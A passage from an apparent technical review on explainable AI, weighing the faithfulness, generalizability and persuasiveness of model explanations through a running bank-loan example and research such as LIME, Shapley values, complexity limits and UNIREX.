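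Researchers can also test fidelity without using a reader's predictions. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that remove one object from a photograph, measure how far the model's answer probabilities shift, and check whether its explanation mentions the object. Across eight models, explanations sometimes left out an object whose removal had a large effect and mentioned one whose removal had little effect. An explanation that listed everything in the picture would never miss an important object, so the main measure is the correlation between mentions and the size of the shift. However, an explanation can mention an object without giving it as a reason for the answer.

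An explanation can also predict a model's behavior without describing its mechanism. The postcode rule has a gain of 100% for both the direct and the override program, and only interventions on the internal steps can distinguish them. Conversely, a low gain doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Chen and colleagues note that a complete list of a model's weights is perfectly faithful but would hardly help a person predict anything.

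### What people read into an explanation

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a complication in the case for keeping users out of tests of fidelity. The paper studies text classifiers in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor receives only those words and makes the decision. Researchers usually count the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably received nothing else.

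But the selector may already have made the decision. It could, for example, highlight the beginning of the text for one answer and the end for another, and the predictor could learn this code and ignore what the words mean. Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict the classifiers' decisions from the positions of the highlighted words alone. On news articles with four possible topics, they got between 35% and 42% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Nothing in the design prevents the predictors from using such a code, though this result doesn't prove that they did.

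In another of their examples, a selector classifies a film review as negative because it contains the word "Iran". It then gives the predictor only the word "disappointed", which is also in the review. The highlight accurately shows the predictor's input, but a user would conclude that the model had simply misinterpreted "disappointed".

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish the causal chain in the model from the intentions that people read into it. For instance, people who see a highlight assume that the model summarized the text before deciding. An explanation has *aligned faithfulness* if the causal chain it gives is accurate and behaves as people assume. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that only an interpretation can have this property, because the evidence behind it, such as attention weights, has no meaning by itself.

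Users' assumptions determine what they conclude from an explanation, but whether that conclusion is true depends on the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject plausibility as a goal, arguing that users want to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. Their argument implies that a user-swap test should compare what two audiences conclude about the model rather than the displays they see, because audiences who understand a highlight differently may need different displays to learn the same fact.

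Their remedy is to have the model decide first, using the full text. The selector then picks some words, and a final step checks that the model would make the same decision from those words alone. Such a highlight shows only that these words support the decision. In the film review, if "disappointed" alone also led to a negative decision, the highlight would not reveal the influence of "Iran".

### Explanations people can act on

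In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit explanations that language models give of their own answers. Such models can answer differently from run to run, which undermines the model assumption, and a missing comma can change their answers, which undermines the prediction assumption. They may also keep predicting a sentiment after every word expressing it has been deleted, which makes deletion tests hard to interpret.

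Researchers can work around some of these problems. Mayne and colleagues showed that repeated runs can be used to measure the randomness. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that if an answer stays the same after the words that supposedly caused it are deleted, that can be evidence against the explanation. They also argue that language models have no access to the processes behind their answers, but a model's own explanations have a small advantage over borrowed ones, which is some evidence against the strongest version of that view.

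Herrewijnen and colleagues propose to judge these explanations by actionability as well, meaning how much they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. They call actionability a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it", and say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Judging actionability too is fair, since a faithful explanation can be too technical for anyone to use. Researchers could test whether non-experts learn when to override a model, whether decisions become more accurate or faster, and whether groups consider a wider range of arguments.

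Elsewhere, however, they suggest valuing the explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as accounts of how the model reached its answer. Whether that is safe depends on what people use the explanation for. A doctor can check the evidence for and against a diagnosis without knowing whether the model relied on it, but a refused loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs a true statement about the model. Of the 50 people the bank refuses, 45 have both a missed payment and a flagged postcode. If one of them clears their record because of the missed-payment rule and reapplies from the same address, the model will refuse them again.

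## Must one property be given up to gain another?

An explanation can score well on all three properties. If the bank replaced its model with the missed-payment rule, the rule would predict every default, describe the new model exactly and satisfy eight of the ten loan officers. The properties conflict when a model is complicated, when it makes mistakes, or when it relies on a real pattern that people don't expect.

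### Fidelity against persuasiveness

A completely faithful explanation of a complicated model has to be long, and long explanations are hard to understand, so the conflict between fidelity and ease of understanding is unavoidable. Fidelity conflicts with plausibility only when the model works in a way that its users don't expect.

#### A penalty for complexity

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a compromise between fidelity and comprehension into LIME, the method that fits a simple surrogate to a model's scores near one input. From a family *G* of possible surrogates, such as weighted sums, LIME picks the one with the lowest total of two terms:

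$$\xi(x)=\operatorname*{arg\,min}_{g\in G}\;\Big[\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(s(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g)\Big]$$

The sum measures the local misfit over altered copies *z* of the input *x*, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies closer to *x*. $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of features with a nonzero weight.

Suppose a score is the sum of four independent yes-or-no features, which add 4, 3, 2 and 1 points and are each present in half of the equally weighted copies. Each feature's share of the variation in the score is proportional to the square of its points. A surrogate that uses only the largest feature therefore captures 16/30 of the variation and misses 14/30, or about 0.47.

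| Features in the surrogate | Variation missed | Total with a penalty of 0.1 per feature | Total with a penalty of 0.2 per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The best surrogate has three features with the smaller penalty and two with the larger one. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use a simpler penalty: zero up to a fixed number of words and infinite beyond it. They suggest the limit could be as high as the user can handle, but keep it constant in their experiments.

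The penalty uses length as a stand-in for ease of understanding because a program can count words or weights but can't check whether anyone has understood them. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the mental effort an explanation requires, but find that all the formulas for it measure some kind of size. Size is a good guide in extreme cases, since nobody can follow a prediction that depends on thousands of features, even if every weight is visible. It is a poorer guide among short explanations. In experiments by Lage and colleagues, newly defined terms slowed people down more than longer rules did.

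#### The complexity gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that an explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong about it somewhere. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K(g)*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *g*. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line loop can print them, while a record of two million coin flips usually has no description much shorter than itself.

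The theorem applies to any model *f* and explanation *g* that both turn inputs into outputs. For some fixed constant *c*,

$$K(g)<K(f)-c\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; g(x)\neq f(x)\text{ for at least one input }x$$

If *g* agreed with *f* on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*. Then *K(f)* could not be larger than *K(g)*, which contradicts the assumption.

*K(f)*, the model's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces the model's outputs, and it can be much smaller than the model. For example, a neural network with a million weights might refuse exactly the applicants with a flagged postcode. That rule matches every output and is far shorter than the list of weights. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so an auditor can't use the theorem to work out how short an exact explanation of a particular network could be.

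The theorem also guarantees only one disagreement. Suppose a bank's model follows the postcode rule for all but 1,000 of a million possible applications, and the exceptions have no pattern. The postcode rule matches the model on 99.9% of applications. There are about $2^{11{,}400}$ ways to choose 1,000 exceptions out of a million, so a complete explanation typically needs around 11,400 more bits to list them. Except for applicants whose own cases are on the list, most readers would be better off without it.

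Rao also concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. The gap theorem alone doesn't support this, because an explanation that is wrong about one application in a million has negligible error for most purposes.

#### Performance, length and complete fidelity

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit that also takes into account how well the AI system does its task. It covers systems with random outputs, such as language models, and uses three quantities:

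- *Perplexity* is 1/*Q(y|x)*, where *Q(y|x)* is the probability that the system gives the correct output *y* for input *x*. Its logarithm, in bits, is 0 if the system always gives the correct output and 1 if it does so half the time.
- The *conditional complexity* *C(y|x)* is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *y* when given *x*.
- A *completely faithful explanation* $e_x$ is a text from which a fixed program can compute the probability of every possible output for *x*, to any precision. Its length in bits is $|e_x|$.

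Averaged over the inputs and correct outputs of the task, they satisfy

$$\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 Q(y|x)\big]+\mathbb E\big[|e_x|+2\log_2(|e_x|+1)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[C(y|x)\big]+c$$

where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the system or the task, and may be negative.

To prove this, Suzuki and Wang use the explanation to build a program that prints *y* from *x*. Anyone who has the explanation can compute the probability of every output and assign shorter codes to likelier outputs. The code for *y* needs about $-\log_2 Q(y|x)$ bits. The program consists of a fixed decoder, the explanation and this code, so its length can't be less than *C(y|x)*. The small logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

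Suppose the correct answer to one question is an access key of 5,000 random bits. No short program prints the key, so its complexity is about 5,000. The table compares three systems, omitting the constant and the logarithmic term.

| System | Log-perplexity | Minimum length of a completely faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Has stored the whole key | 0 bits | 5,000 bits |
| Has stored 4,000 bits and guesses the rest | 1,000 bits | 4,000 bits |
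| Guesses every bit | 5,000 bits | almost nothing |

An explanation of a system has to contain whatever the system has stored about the answer. A system that guesses is easy to describe ("it flips a coin 5,000 times") but useless.

A model's code and weights are always a completely faithful explanation, but a person can't read them all. Suzuki and Wang calculate that someone who read day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. A model with a billion 16-bit weights, which is small by 2026 standards, would take four years to read.

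#### How much the proofs rule out

A shorter complete explanation might exist, so the four-year figure may not be the minimum. The minimum depends on the task's complexity, which Suzuki and Wang accept is practically impossible to compute. They argue that tasks such as writing text are probably complex, since nobody did them well before large models. This is a reasonable hypothesis about the tasks, but it is not part of the proof.

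The inequality often does little to constrain explanations of single outputs. A very short program can print "refuse", so the inequality puts almost no constraint on an explanation of one loan decision. A program that prints a chatbot's reply never needs to be much longer than the reply, so the inequality can't require an explanation of that reply to be much longer either. The constraint becomes stronger for the whole system, when *x* is a large batch of questions and *y* is all the answers.

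Both theorems concern only complete fidelity and length, and neither limits how faithful a short explanation can be if some errors are allowed. They also don't cover plausibility. The postcode rule and the missed-payment rule are equally short, but the loan officers prefer the missed-payment rule. A short explanation can also be hard to understand. For example, most readers may not understand a single line of unfamiliar algebra.

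#### True but incomplete

Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behavior that matter for its use. Such an explanation can be completely accurate about the behavior it covers. For example, "The model would have approved you at an unflagged postcode" is one sentence however complicated the model is, and a bank can check it by running the model once more. But the applicant doesn't learn from it whether any other change would have led to approval. Yang and colleagues similarly note that showing users only the top few features makes an explanation easier to evaluate but doesn't give them a full view of the model.

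Another option is to explain the model only near one input. Rao proves that for a given limit on complexity, the lowest possible worst-case error near an input is never higher than the lowest possible over all inputs. This holds because the best global explanation can also be used locally, where its largest error can't exceed its largest error overall. But a local explanation may be wrong about other applicants, and wider neighborhoods are harder to fit.

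Local explanations can also be unfaithful even near the input they explain. A weighted sum will not fit a model whose scores curve sharply there. The features used in the explanation may also be unable to express what the model responds to. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of image patches can explain. LIME can at least measure how poorly its explanation fits the model on the altered copies of the input and report this to the user. The limit that Suzuki and Wang proved still applies to local explanations that must be completely faithful, because their inequality holds for each input separately.

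The remaining option is to use a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation. Such a model may be less accurate. The decision sets of Lakkaraju and colleagues, for example, did slightly worse than a random forest. The bank would lose no accuracy, because the missed-payment rule, which is simpler than most models, is more accurate than the bank's current model.

### Generalizability against fidelity

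A faithful account of a flawed model misdescribes the world. For yes-or-no decisions, the size of this conflict follows from Zhou's formulas. If the model is wrong in a share *ε* of cases, then any rule *g* satisfies

$$\text{fidelity}(g)+\text{accuracy}(g)\le 2-\varepsilon$$

because a rule loses a point on one measure or the other wherever the model is wrong. The bank's two rules both reach this limit, with a sum of 1.9.

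If generalizability means accuracy about the world, it conflicts with fidelity for any model that makes mistakes, though the conflict shrinks as the model improves. If it means that an explanation matches the model on new inputs, then it is a form of fidelity and the two can't conflict.

Yang and colleagues note that an explanation can be highly faithful and still poor because the model performs badly, and they want fidelity tests to take the model's performance into account. This would make fidelity scores less useful. In the second city, where the bank's model is wrong about half of the applicants, the faithful explanation reveals why. Lowering its score because of the model's errors would hide how well it explains them.

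#### True to the model or true to the data

The same conflict appears in attributions, even for a model that makes no mistakes. Calculating Shapley values requires the model's average output when only some features are known, and there is more than one way to fill in the others. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two:

- The *interventional* method draws the unknown features from the whole population, ignoring the known ones.
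- The *observational* method draws them only from people who share the known features.

For an applicant to the bank with both a missed payment and a flagged postcode, the average refusal rates are as follows.

| What is known | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Missed payment | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Flagged postcode | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The observational figure is 0.9 because 45 of the 50 people with a missed payment also have a flagged postcode. Learning about the missed payment first raises the refusal rate by 0.4, and learning about it second adds nothing. Its observational Shapley value is the average over both orders, which is 0.2, and the postcode's is 0.3. The interventional method gives the missed payment 0 and the postcode 0.5.

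The interventional values are true to the model, which doesn't use missed payments, while the observational values are true to the data, where missed payments and flagged postcodes tend to occur together. In the second city they don't, and both methods give 0 for missed payments and 0.5 for flagged postcodes. The observational values would therefore change between the cities even though the model stayed the same. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) attributes this kind of disagreement to differences in how methods use the model, the training data and the context of the explanation.

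Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and that a refused loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model. They trained a model to predict default on data from LendingClub, a lending site, and then set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, starting with those that had the highest Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the features were ranked by interventional Shapley values. This result was almost certain in advance because the model was linear, and in a linear model a feature's interventional value is the amount by which the log-odds change when that feature is set to its average.

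A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares less about any one model. To test this case, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They used a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes because it assigns importance to correlated genes that the model dropped.

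They also avoided the conflict by using an Elastic Net model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. Its interventional values identified the true genes about as well as the Lasso model's observational values did. Training the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the observational values had taken six hours. So a researcher who can choose the model can often get attributions that are both true to the model and useful for studying the world. An applicant or auditor who can't change the model doesn't have this option.

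The interventional method can combine feature values to describe people who could not exist, and the observational method can give credit to features that the model doesn't use. In a mortality model that excluded body mass index, the observational method still gave credit to the index because it was correlated with waist size and other features. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help detect a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive feature. But the credit alone doesn't prove such reliance, as the missed payments in the bank example show. Researchers still use both methods, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares them on US census data.

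#### Useful features unrelated to the outcome

A faithful explanation can mislead people about the world even if the model is always right and the explanation names only features it uses. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024; updated April 2026) attributes this to suppressors, which are features that have no statistical association with the outcome but help the model remove noise from another feature.

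One of their examples is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so the model has to correct for it. With assumed numbers:

| Age | Blood pressure if healthy | Blood pressure if ill |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 120 | 140 |
| 80 | 140 | 160 |

A blood pressure reading of 140 means a 40-year-old is ill but an 80-year-old is healthy. A model that subtracts half the person's age from the reading gets 100 for every healthy person and 120 for every ill person, so it is always right. If the four groups are equally large, a model without age would be right only 75% of the time.

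An explanation that left out age would be unfaithful to the model. But a doctor who sees age in the explanation may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes the general case, in which one feature is signal plus noise, another is the same noise alone, and weights of 1 and −1 recover the signal exactly.

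Haufe and colleagues list many methods that give importance to suppressors, including gradients, LIME and counterfactual explanations. Simple models have the same problem. Anyone can read the formula "blood pressure minus half of age", but to tell whether age is related to the disease, a reader also needs to know how the features are related in the data.

Tests that remove features give higher scores to explanations that include age, because the model performs worse without it. Haufe and colleagues consider this a flaw in the tests. It seems fairer to say that the tests measure the model correctly, and that people make a mistake when they treat the result as a fact about the disease.

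Even the claim that the model "uses" age depends on whether blood pressure changes with it. If someone edits only the age of an ill 40-year-old to 80, the result falls from 120 to 100 and the model classifies the person as healthy. If the person really reaches 80 and is still ill, their blood pressure rises to 160 and the result stays at 120.

Haufe and colleagues want explanation methods to have the *statistical association property*, meaning that a feature receives importance only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. This would help a doctor looking for risk factors, but a developer who wants to know which data the model needs would be worse off. They agree that no single explanation can serve every purpose.

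The property can also exclude real causes. Suppose people get a disease if they have exactly one of two genes, and each gene occurs independently in half of the population. Half of the people with a given gene are ill, and so are half of those without it, so neither gene is associated with the disease on its own, even though together they determine who gets it. Haufe and colleagues say scientists hope to use explanation methods to discover interactions between genes, among other things.

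Reporting both a suppressor's weight in the model and its pattern avoids the conflict. The Pattern method, which Haufe and colleagues recommend for linear models, relates the model's output to each feature separately. In the example, age has a weight of −½ but a pattern of zero, because the average result is the same at 40 and at 80. A doctor who sees both numbers can tell that the model relies on age but that age is not a risk factor.

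Advice based on a model needs the same care, because an explanation can be right about how to change the model's decision even when that change doesn't reduce the risk. If an applicant with a missed payment moves out of an area that the bank's model flags, the model will approve the loan, but the applicant will still default.

### Generalizability against persuasiveness

An explanation can contain a correct finding about the world that people reject because it is unfamiliar. The doctors Yang and colleagues describe, who have incomplete knowledge of a new disease, could make this mistake. Yang and colleagues want tests that distinguish such findings from noise, but they don't propose any.

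On familiar subjects, people often favor explanations that generalize. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that was 94% accurate at distinguishing messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. Using LIME, they found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those messages were about atheism. Most people would rightly reject this as an explanation of how the topics differ, because the pattern is an accident of the data. In another of their experiments, non-experts who saw LIME's explanations could tell which of two classifiers would do better in the real world.

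In medicine, a surprising feature is harder to judge because it can appear in an explanation for several reasons.

| Reason the feature appears | Does the model use it? | Is it associated with the disease in the training data? | Is it associated with the disease in new patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new finding | yes | yes | yes |
| A suppressor, such as age in the example | yes | no | no |
| An accident of the data, such as a patient's ID number | yes | yes | no |
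| A false explanation | no | possibly | possibly |

The ID number comes from a real case, cited by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which the number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A doctor is right to reject it as a medical finding. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) warns that with a suppressor, the doctor may correctly doubt that the feature is related to the disease but wrongly conclude that the model is unreliable. It adds that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors affect explanations in practice.

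The conflict between generalizability and persuasiveness is avoidable because people can change their minds when they see more evidence. When an explanation cites a surprising feature, a fidelity test can show whether the model uses it, and data from other hospitals can show whether its association with the outcome holds there. Suppose that 10 out of 100 surprising features are real findings, and that a check on new patients confirms 80% of the real ones and 5% of the others. The check would confirm 8 real findings and about 4.5 false ones, so a confirmed feature would have a 64% chance of being real, compared with 10% before. A doctor who rejected all 100 features without checking would be right about 90 of them but would miss all 10 real findings. For a rare or new disease, though, there may be too few patients to run the check.

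## How can the three properties be weighed together?

When no explanation is best on every property, whoever chooses one has to decide how much of one property to give up for another. They could add up weighted scores, rank the properties by priority, set a minimum for one property and maximize another, or list every Pareto-optimal option, meaning every option for which no alternative is at least as good on all properties and better on at least one. The choice between the bank's two rules depends on the method. In this example, generalizability is a rule's accuracy about defaults, fidelity is its agreement with the model, and persuasiveness is the share of loan officers who accept it.

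| Rule | Generalizability | Fidelity | Persuasiveness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Postcode | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

### Weighted sums

Yang and colleagues suggested a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the application and its users. If *G*, *F* and *P* are an explanation's scores on the three properties, its total is

$$w_G\,G+w_F\,F+w_P\,P,\qquad w_G+w_F+w_P=1$$

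With equal weights, the missed-payment rule wins by 0.90 to 0.73, although it is false. If fidelity has weight *w* and the other two properties share the rest equally, the missed-payment rule still scores 0.9, because its fidelity score and the average of its other two scores are both 0.9. The postcode rule scores 0.6 + 0.4*w*, so it wins only if *w* is above 0.75. A bank that considered fidelity twice as important as each of the other properties (*w* = 0.5) would still choose the false rule.

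This happens because approval can make up for false statements about the model. With equal weights, persuading one more officer out of ten adds as much to the total as correctly describing ten more of the 100 decisions.

Weighted sums can also miss balanced explanations. Suppose three explanations score (1.0, 0.2), (0.55, 0.55) and (0.2, 1.0) on two properties, and the weights sum to 1. The middle one always totals 0.55. With equal weights the other two total 0.6 each, and with any other weights one of them totals more. So no weighting selects the middle one, even though it may be the only one acceptable on both properties.

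The bank could face the same problem. A combined rule might be that the model refuses people who have both a missed payment and a flagged postcode. This rule matches 95 of the model's decisions and 95 of the outcomes. If five of the ten officers accept it, its scores are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5. The other two rules' scores average 0.95, 0.95 and 0.55, so the combined rule can never beat both of them.

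In *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025) reject weighted sums for the more practical reason that people usually pick the weights arbitrarily. It would be hard, for example, to justify weights of 0.8 and 0.2 over 0.67 and 0.33.

### Priorities and minimums

Under a strict order of priority, the bank chooses the explanation that does best on the most important property and uses the next property only to break ties. It would choose the postcode rule if fidelity came first, and the missed-payment rule if it followed the 2019 tiers from the base up, which puts generalizability first. Doyle-Finch and Freitas argue that people find it easier to rank goals than to give them numerical weights, though they admit that some goals have no natural order.

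A tiny difference in the top property shouldn't decide the choice, so differences up to a tolerance, typically 0.01 to 0.05, count as ties. But this can make the comparisons circular. Suppose the bank puts fidelity first and persuasiveness second, with a tolerance of 0.05. The combined rule beats the postcode rule because they tie on fidelity and more officers accept the combined rule. The missed-payment rule beats the combined rule for the same reason. Yet the postcode rule beats the missed-payment rule because its fidelity is 0.1 higher. The winner then depends on which pair the bank compares first. Comparing every option with the most faithful one avoids this problem, and here it selects the combined rule.

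Doyle-Finch and Freitas tested a method that gives some goals priority over others when producing counterfactual explanations, such as "your loan would be approved if your salary were £50,000 instead of £35,000". Their top priority was validity, which is mainly whether the suggested change alters the model's decision. Across three kinds of model and five data sets, their method did clearly better on validity than an existing method based on Pareto-optimality, and about as well on the other three goals. So putting one property first doesn't always make the results much worse on the others.

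The bank could set a minimum instead of using weights. If it requires a fidelity of at least 0.95, it must choose the postcode rule over the missed-payment rule, however many officers like the latter. The combined rule also reaches 0.95, so if the bank then picks the more persuasive of the two qualifying rules, it will choose the combined rule. But all five of that rule's errors concern people whom the model refuses despite a clean payment record, so its fidelity among the 50 refusals is only 0.90. The bank should therefore apply the minimum to refusals separately.

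Subhash and colleagues describe an existing measure of this kind, effective complexity, which is the lowest complexity that keeps faithfulness at an acceptable level. In the earlier example of a score made up of four features, a surrogate needs three features if it can miss up to 5% of the variation, and two if it can miss up to 20%. Nobody has to decide how much fidelity an extra feature is worth, but choosing the cutoff still takes judgment. Sometimes no explanation that people can understand will meet the cutoff.

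### Listing the Pareto-optimal options

All three of the bank's rules are Pareto-optimal. The claim that the model refuses everybody is not Pareto-optimal, because it is right about only half of the decisions and half of the outcomes, and presumably no officer would accept it. Keeping only the Pareto-optimal options therefore removes explanations that are worse in every way, but it doesn't remove the false missed-payment rule. Doyle-Finch and Freitas add that lists of Pareto-optimal options tend to be long, and that an option can stay on the list because it is excellent at something unimportant.

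Finding the whole list can also take too long. In *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) look for decision trees that imitate a model. They score the trees on how closely they match the model and how understandable they are, using a measure that the user supplies. A fast search proposes trees, and a logic solver then checks that no other tree with scores within a set margin of a proposed tree's scores beats it. A much better tree could still exist outside that margin. The results were close to the true optimum on several benchmarks, and the method produced trees on larger problems where earlier exact methods produced none.

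One way to grade a whole list of options is by hypervolume, the share of the space of possible scores that they cover, measured from the worst score. With (0, 0) as the worst score, the options (1.0, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.0) cover an area of 0.36. Adding (0.55, 0.55) raises this to about 0.48, so the balanced option increases the hypervolume even though weighted sums never select it. *P²CE* (2026) uses hypervolume to compare methods for finding counterfactual explanations that require few and small changes. An older method that guarantees Pareto-optimal results had the larger hypervolume, but it took 100 seconds in one test where the new method took less than one. It was also more likely to suggest changes that would make the applicant an outlier.

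### UNIREX: three goals in one training objective

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, built a weighted sum into the training of text classifiers. Their system has a classifier, which labels the text, and an extractor, which scores how important each word is. The top-scoring words are the rationale. Training minimizes

$$\text{task term}+\alpha\,(\text{faithfulness term})+\beta\,(\text{plausibility term})$$

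The task term measures the classifier's error against the correct labels. The faithfulness term penalizes rationales with poor comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and the plausibility term penalizes differences from the words that human annotators marked. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the last two terms count. The classifier and extractor can be separate language models, or share one network and differ only in their final layers.

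#### A different model to explain

The faithfulness term changes the classifier. Picking the top few words is an all-or-nothing step, so the training method can't work out how to adjust the extractor through it. Instead, the plausibility term teaches the extractor to highlight what people would highlight, and the faithfulness term teaches the classifier to depend on those words. (If they share a network, every term changes the shared part.)

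One of the experiments, by Chan and colleagues, shows how far a classifier can adapt. They trained classifiers of film-review sentences to fit fixed highlights, either the annotators' own or the reverse. Accuracy was between 93% and 94% in both cases, and comprehensiveness was similar, at 0.232 for the annotators' highlights and 0.242 for the reverse. Sufficiency was better for the annotators' highlights, at 0.249 against 0.357 (lower is better).

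An explanation produced this way can be true of the new classifier, but it doesn't explain the old one's decisions. The approach is therefore useful to people building a model, but not to people auditing one.

#### Where the 32.9% came from

To compare systems on all three goals, Chan and colleagues rescale each measure so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets 0. For a measure where higher is better, a system with raw score *z* gets

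$$\text{NRG}(z)=\frac{z-z_{\min}}{z_{\max}-z_{\min}}$$

They call this the normalized relative gain and average it within each goal, then across the three goals. Over five data sets, their best version averaged 0.82, 32.9% higher than the 0.62 of the strongest earlier method, A2R+P. The comparison changes when their results are averaged for each goal separately.

| System | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Task performance | Overall |
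|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2R+P | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| UNIREX, all three terms | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| UNIREX, no faithfulness term | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

The whole gain came from task performance, since plausibility was the same and faithfulness was lower. The faithfulness comparison is a little unfair to UNIREX, because A2R+P's classifier receives only the selected words, which guarantees perfect sufficiency. UNIREX had better comprehensiveness on all five data sets. But the last row shows the same weakness as the loan example. A version not trained to be faithful at all still beat every earlier method overall, because its high scores on the other two goals made up for it.

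Task performance is also a measure of the classifier's accuracy, not of the explanation's generalizability.

Another problem with rescaling is that each explanation's score depends on which others it is compared with. Suppose the bank rescales the scores of its two original rules and gives fidelity a weight of 0.6 and the other two properties 0.2 each. The postcode rule wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If someone adds the useless claim that the model refuses everybody, the rescaled scores change and the missed-payment rule wins by 0.88 to 0.835, even though neither rule has changed.

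Highlights can score well on plausibility even when people can't reliably predict the classifier's output from them. Chan and colleagues asked five people to use the highlighted words in 50 sentences to guess classifiers' predictions. A2R+P's highlights closely matched the annotators', but people guessed its predictions correctly only 41.2% of the time, compared with 83.6% for a version of UNIREX. The A2R+P classifier often gave the wrong label while its highlights supported the right one.

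### Measured trade-offs

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when training makes its explanations more plausible. They combined the usual classification error with a second term that rewards the classifier for recognizing a class from the words that annotators marked rather than from random words. A search algorithm varied the weights of the two terms to produce a series of classifiers, 30 in the main experiment. They explained each one with LIME and measured how consistently the annotators' words ranked above the others, on a scale where 100% is perfect.

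For each data set, they picked one classifier that seemed a good compromise and compared it with the original. These are four of their nine results, in percentage points:

| Data | Classifier | Change in accuracy | Change in plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | DistilBERT, a small language model | −0.80 | +1.11 |
| Hate speech | Simple model based on word counts | −9.35 | +6.96 |
| Film reviews | BERT-Mini, a smaller language model | +0.28 | +0.39 |
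| Tweets | DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 |

The accuracy lost by making explanations more plausible therefore ranges from nothing to more than one point for each point of plausibility gained. The gains may be slightly overstated, because Resck and colleagues picked the classifiers by hand from results on the test data. They also did not ask users what they thought of the explanations.

These curves do not show a trade-off between plausibility and fidelity. Sufficiency improved for most of the chosen classifiers, by 0.25 for DistilBERT on hate speech, while comprehensiveness usually got slightly worse. Part of the improvement may come from the training itself, which included rationales without the surrounding text, because the sufficiency test uses the same kind of fragments.

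The search algorithm tries different weighted sums, so it could miss balanced options. To avoid this, Resck and colleagues kept the problem convex by training only the final layer of the language models. Jacovi and Goldberg object that pursuing plausibility means pursuing persuasion. Resck and colleagues reply that they change how the classifier decides and never train the explanation method to convince anyone. That defense is fair as long as someone checks that the explanations accurately describe the changed classifier.

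In *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) keep the model fixed and optimize the explanation. Users set weights for faithfulness, robustness (similar inputs get similar explanations), smoothness (related features get similar scores) and low complexity, and the method finds the attributions with the best weighted total. Tadesse and colleagues report that all four properties can be optimal at once only if the model is linear.

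For example, suppose a model's score doesn't respond to income for one applicant but rises by 1 per unit of income for a similar applicant. The faithful attributions are 0 and 1. A compromise that minimizes the sum of the squared errors and the squared difference between the two attributions, weighted equally, gives 1/3 and 2/3. The explanations are more alike, but both are wrong, and the first applicant's explanation says that income affects the score when it does not.

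Tadesse and colleagues justify adjustable weights by citing user studies in which different properties helped with different tasks. People who audited a model for compliance did better with faithful explanations, while people who predicted its behavior in "what if" cases did better with robust ones. These results are a good reason to let the task influence how an explanation simplifies the model, but they don't make the two income attributions any more accurate.

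### Measures as training targets

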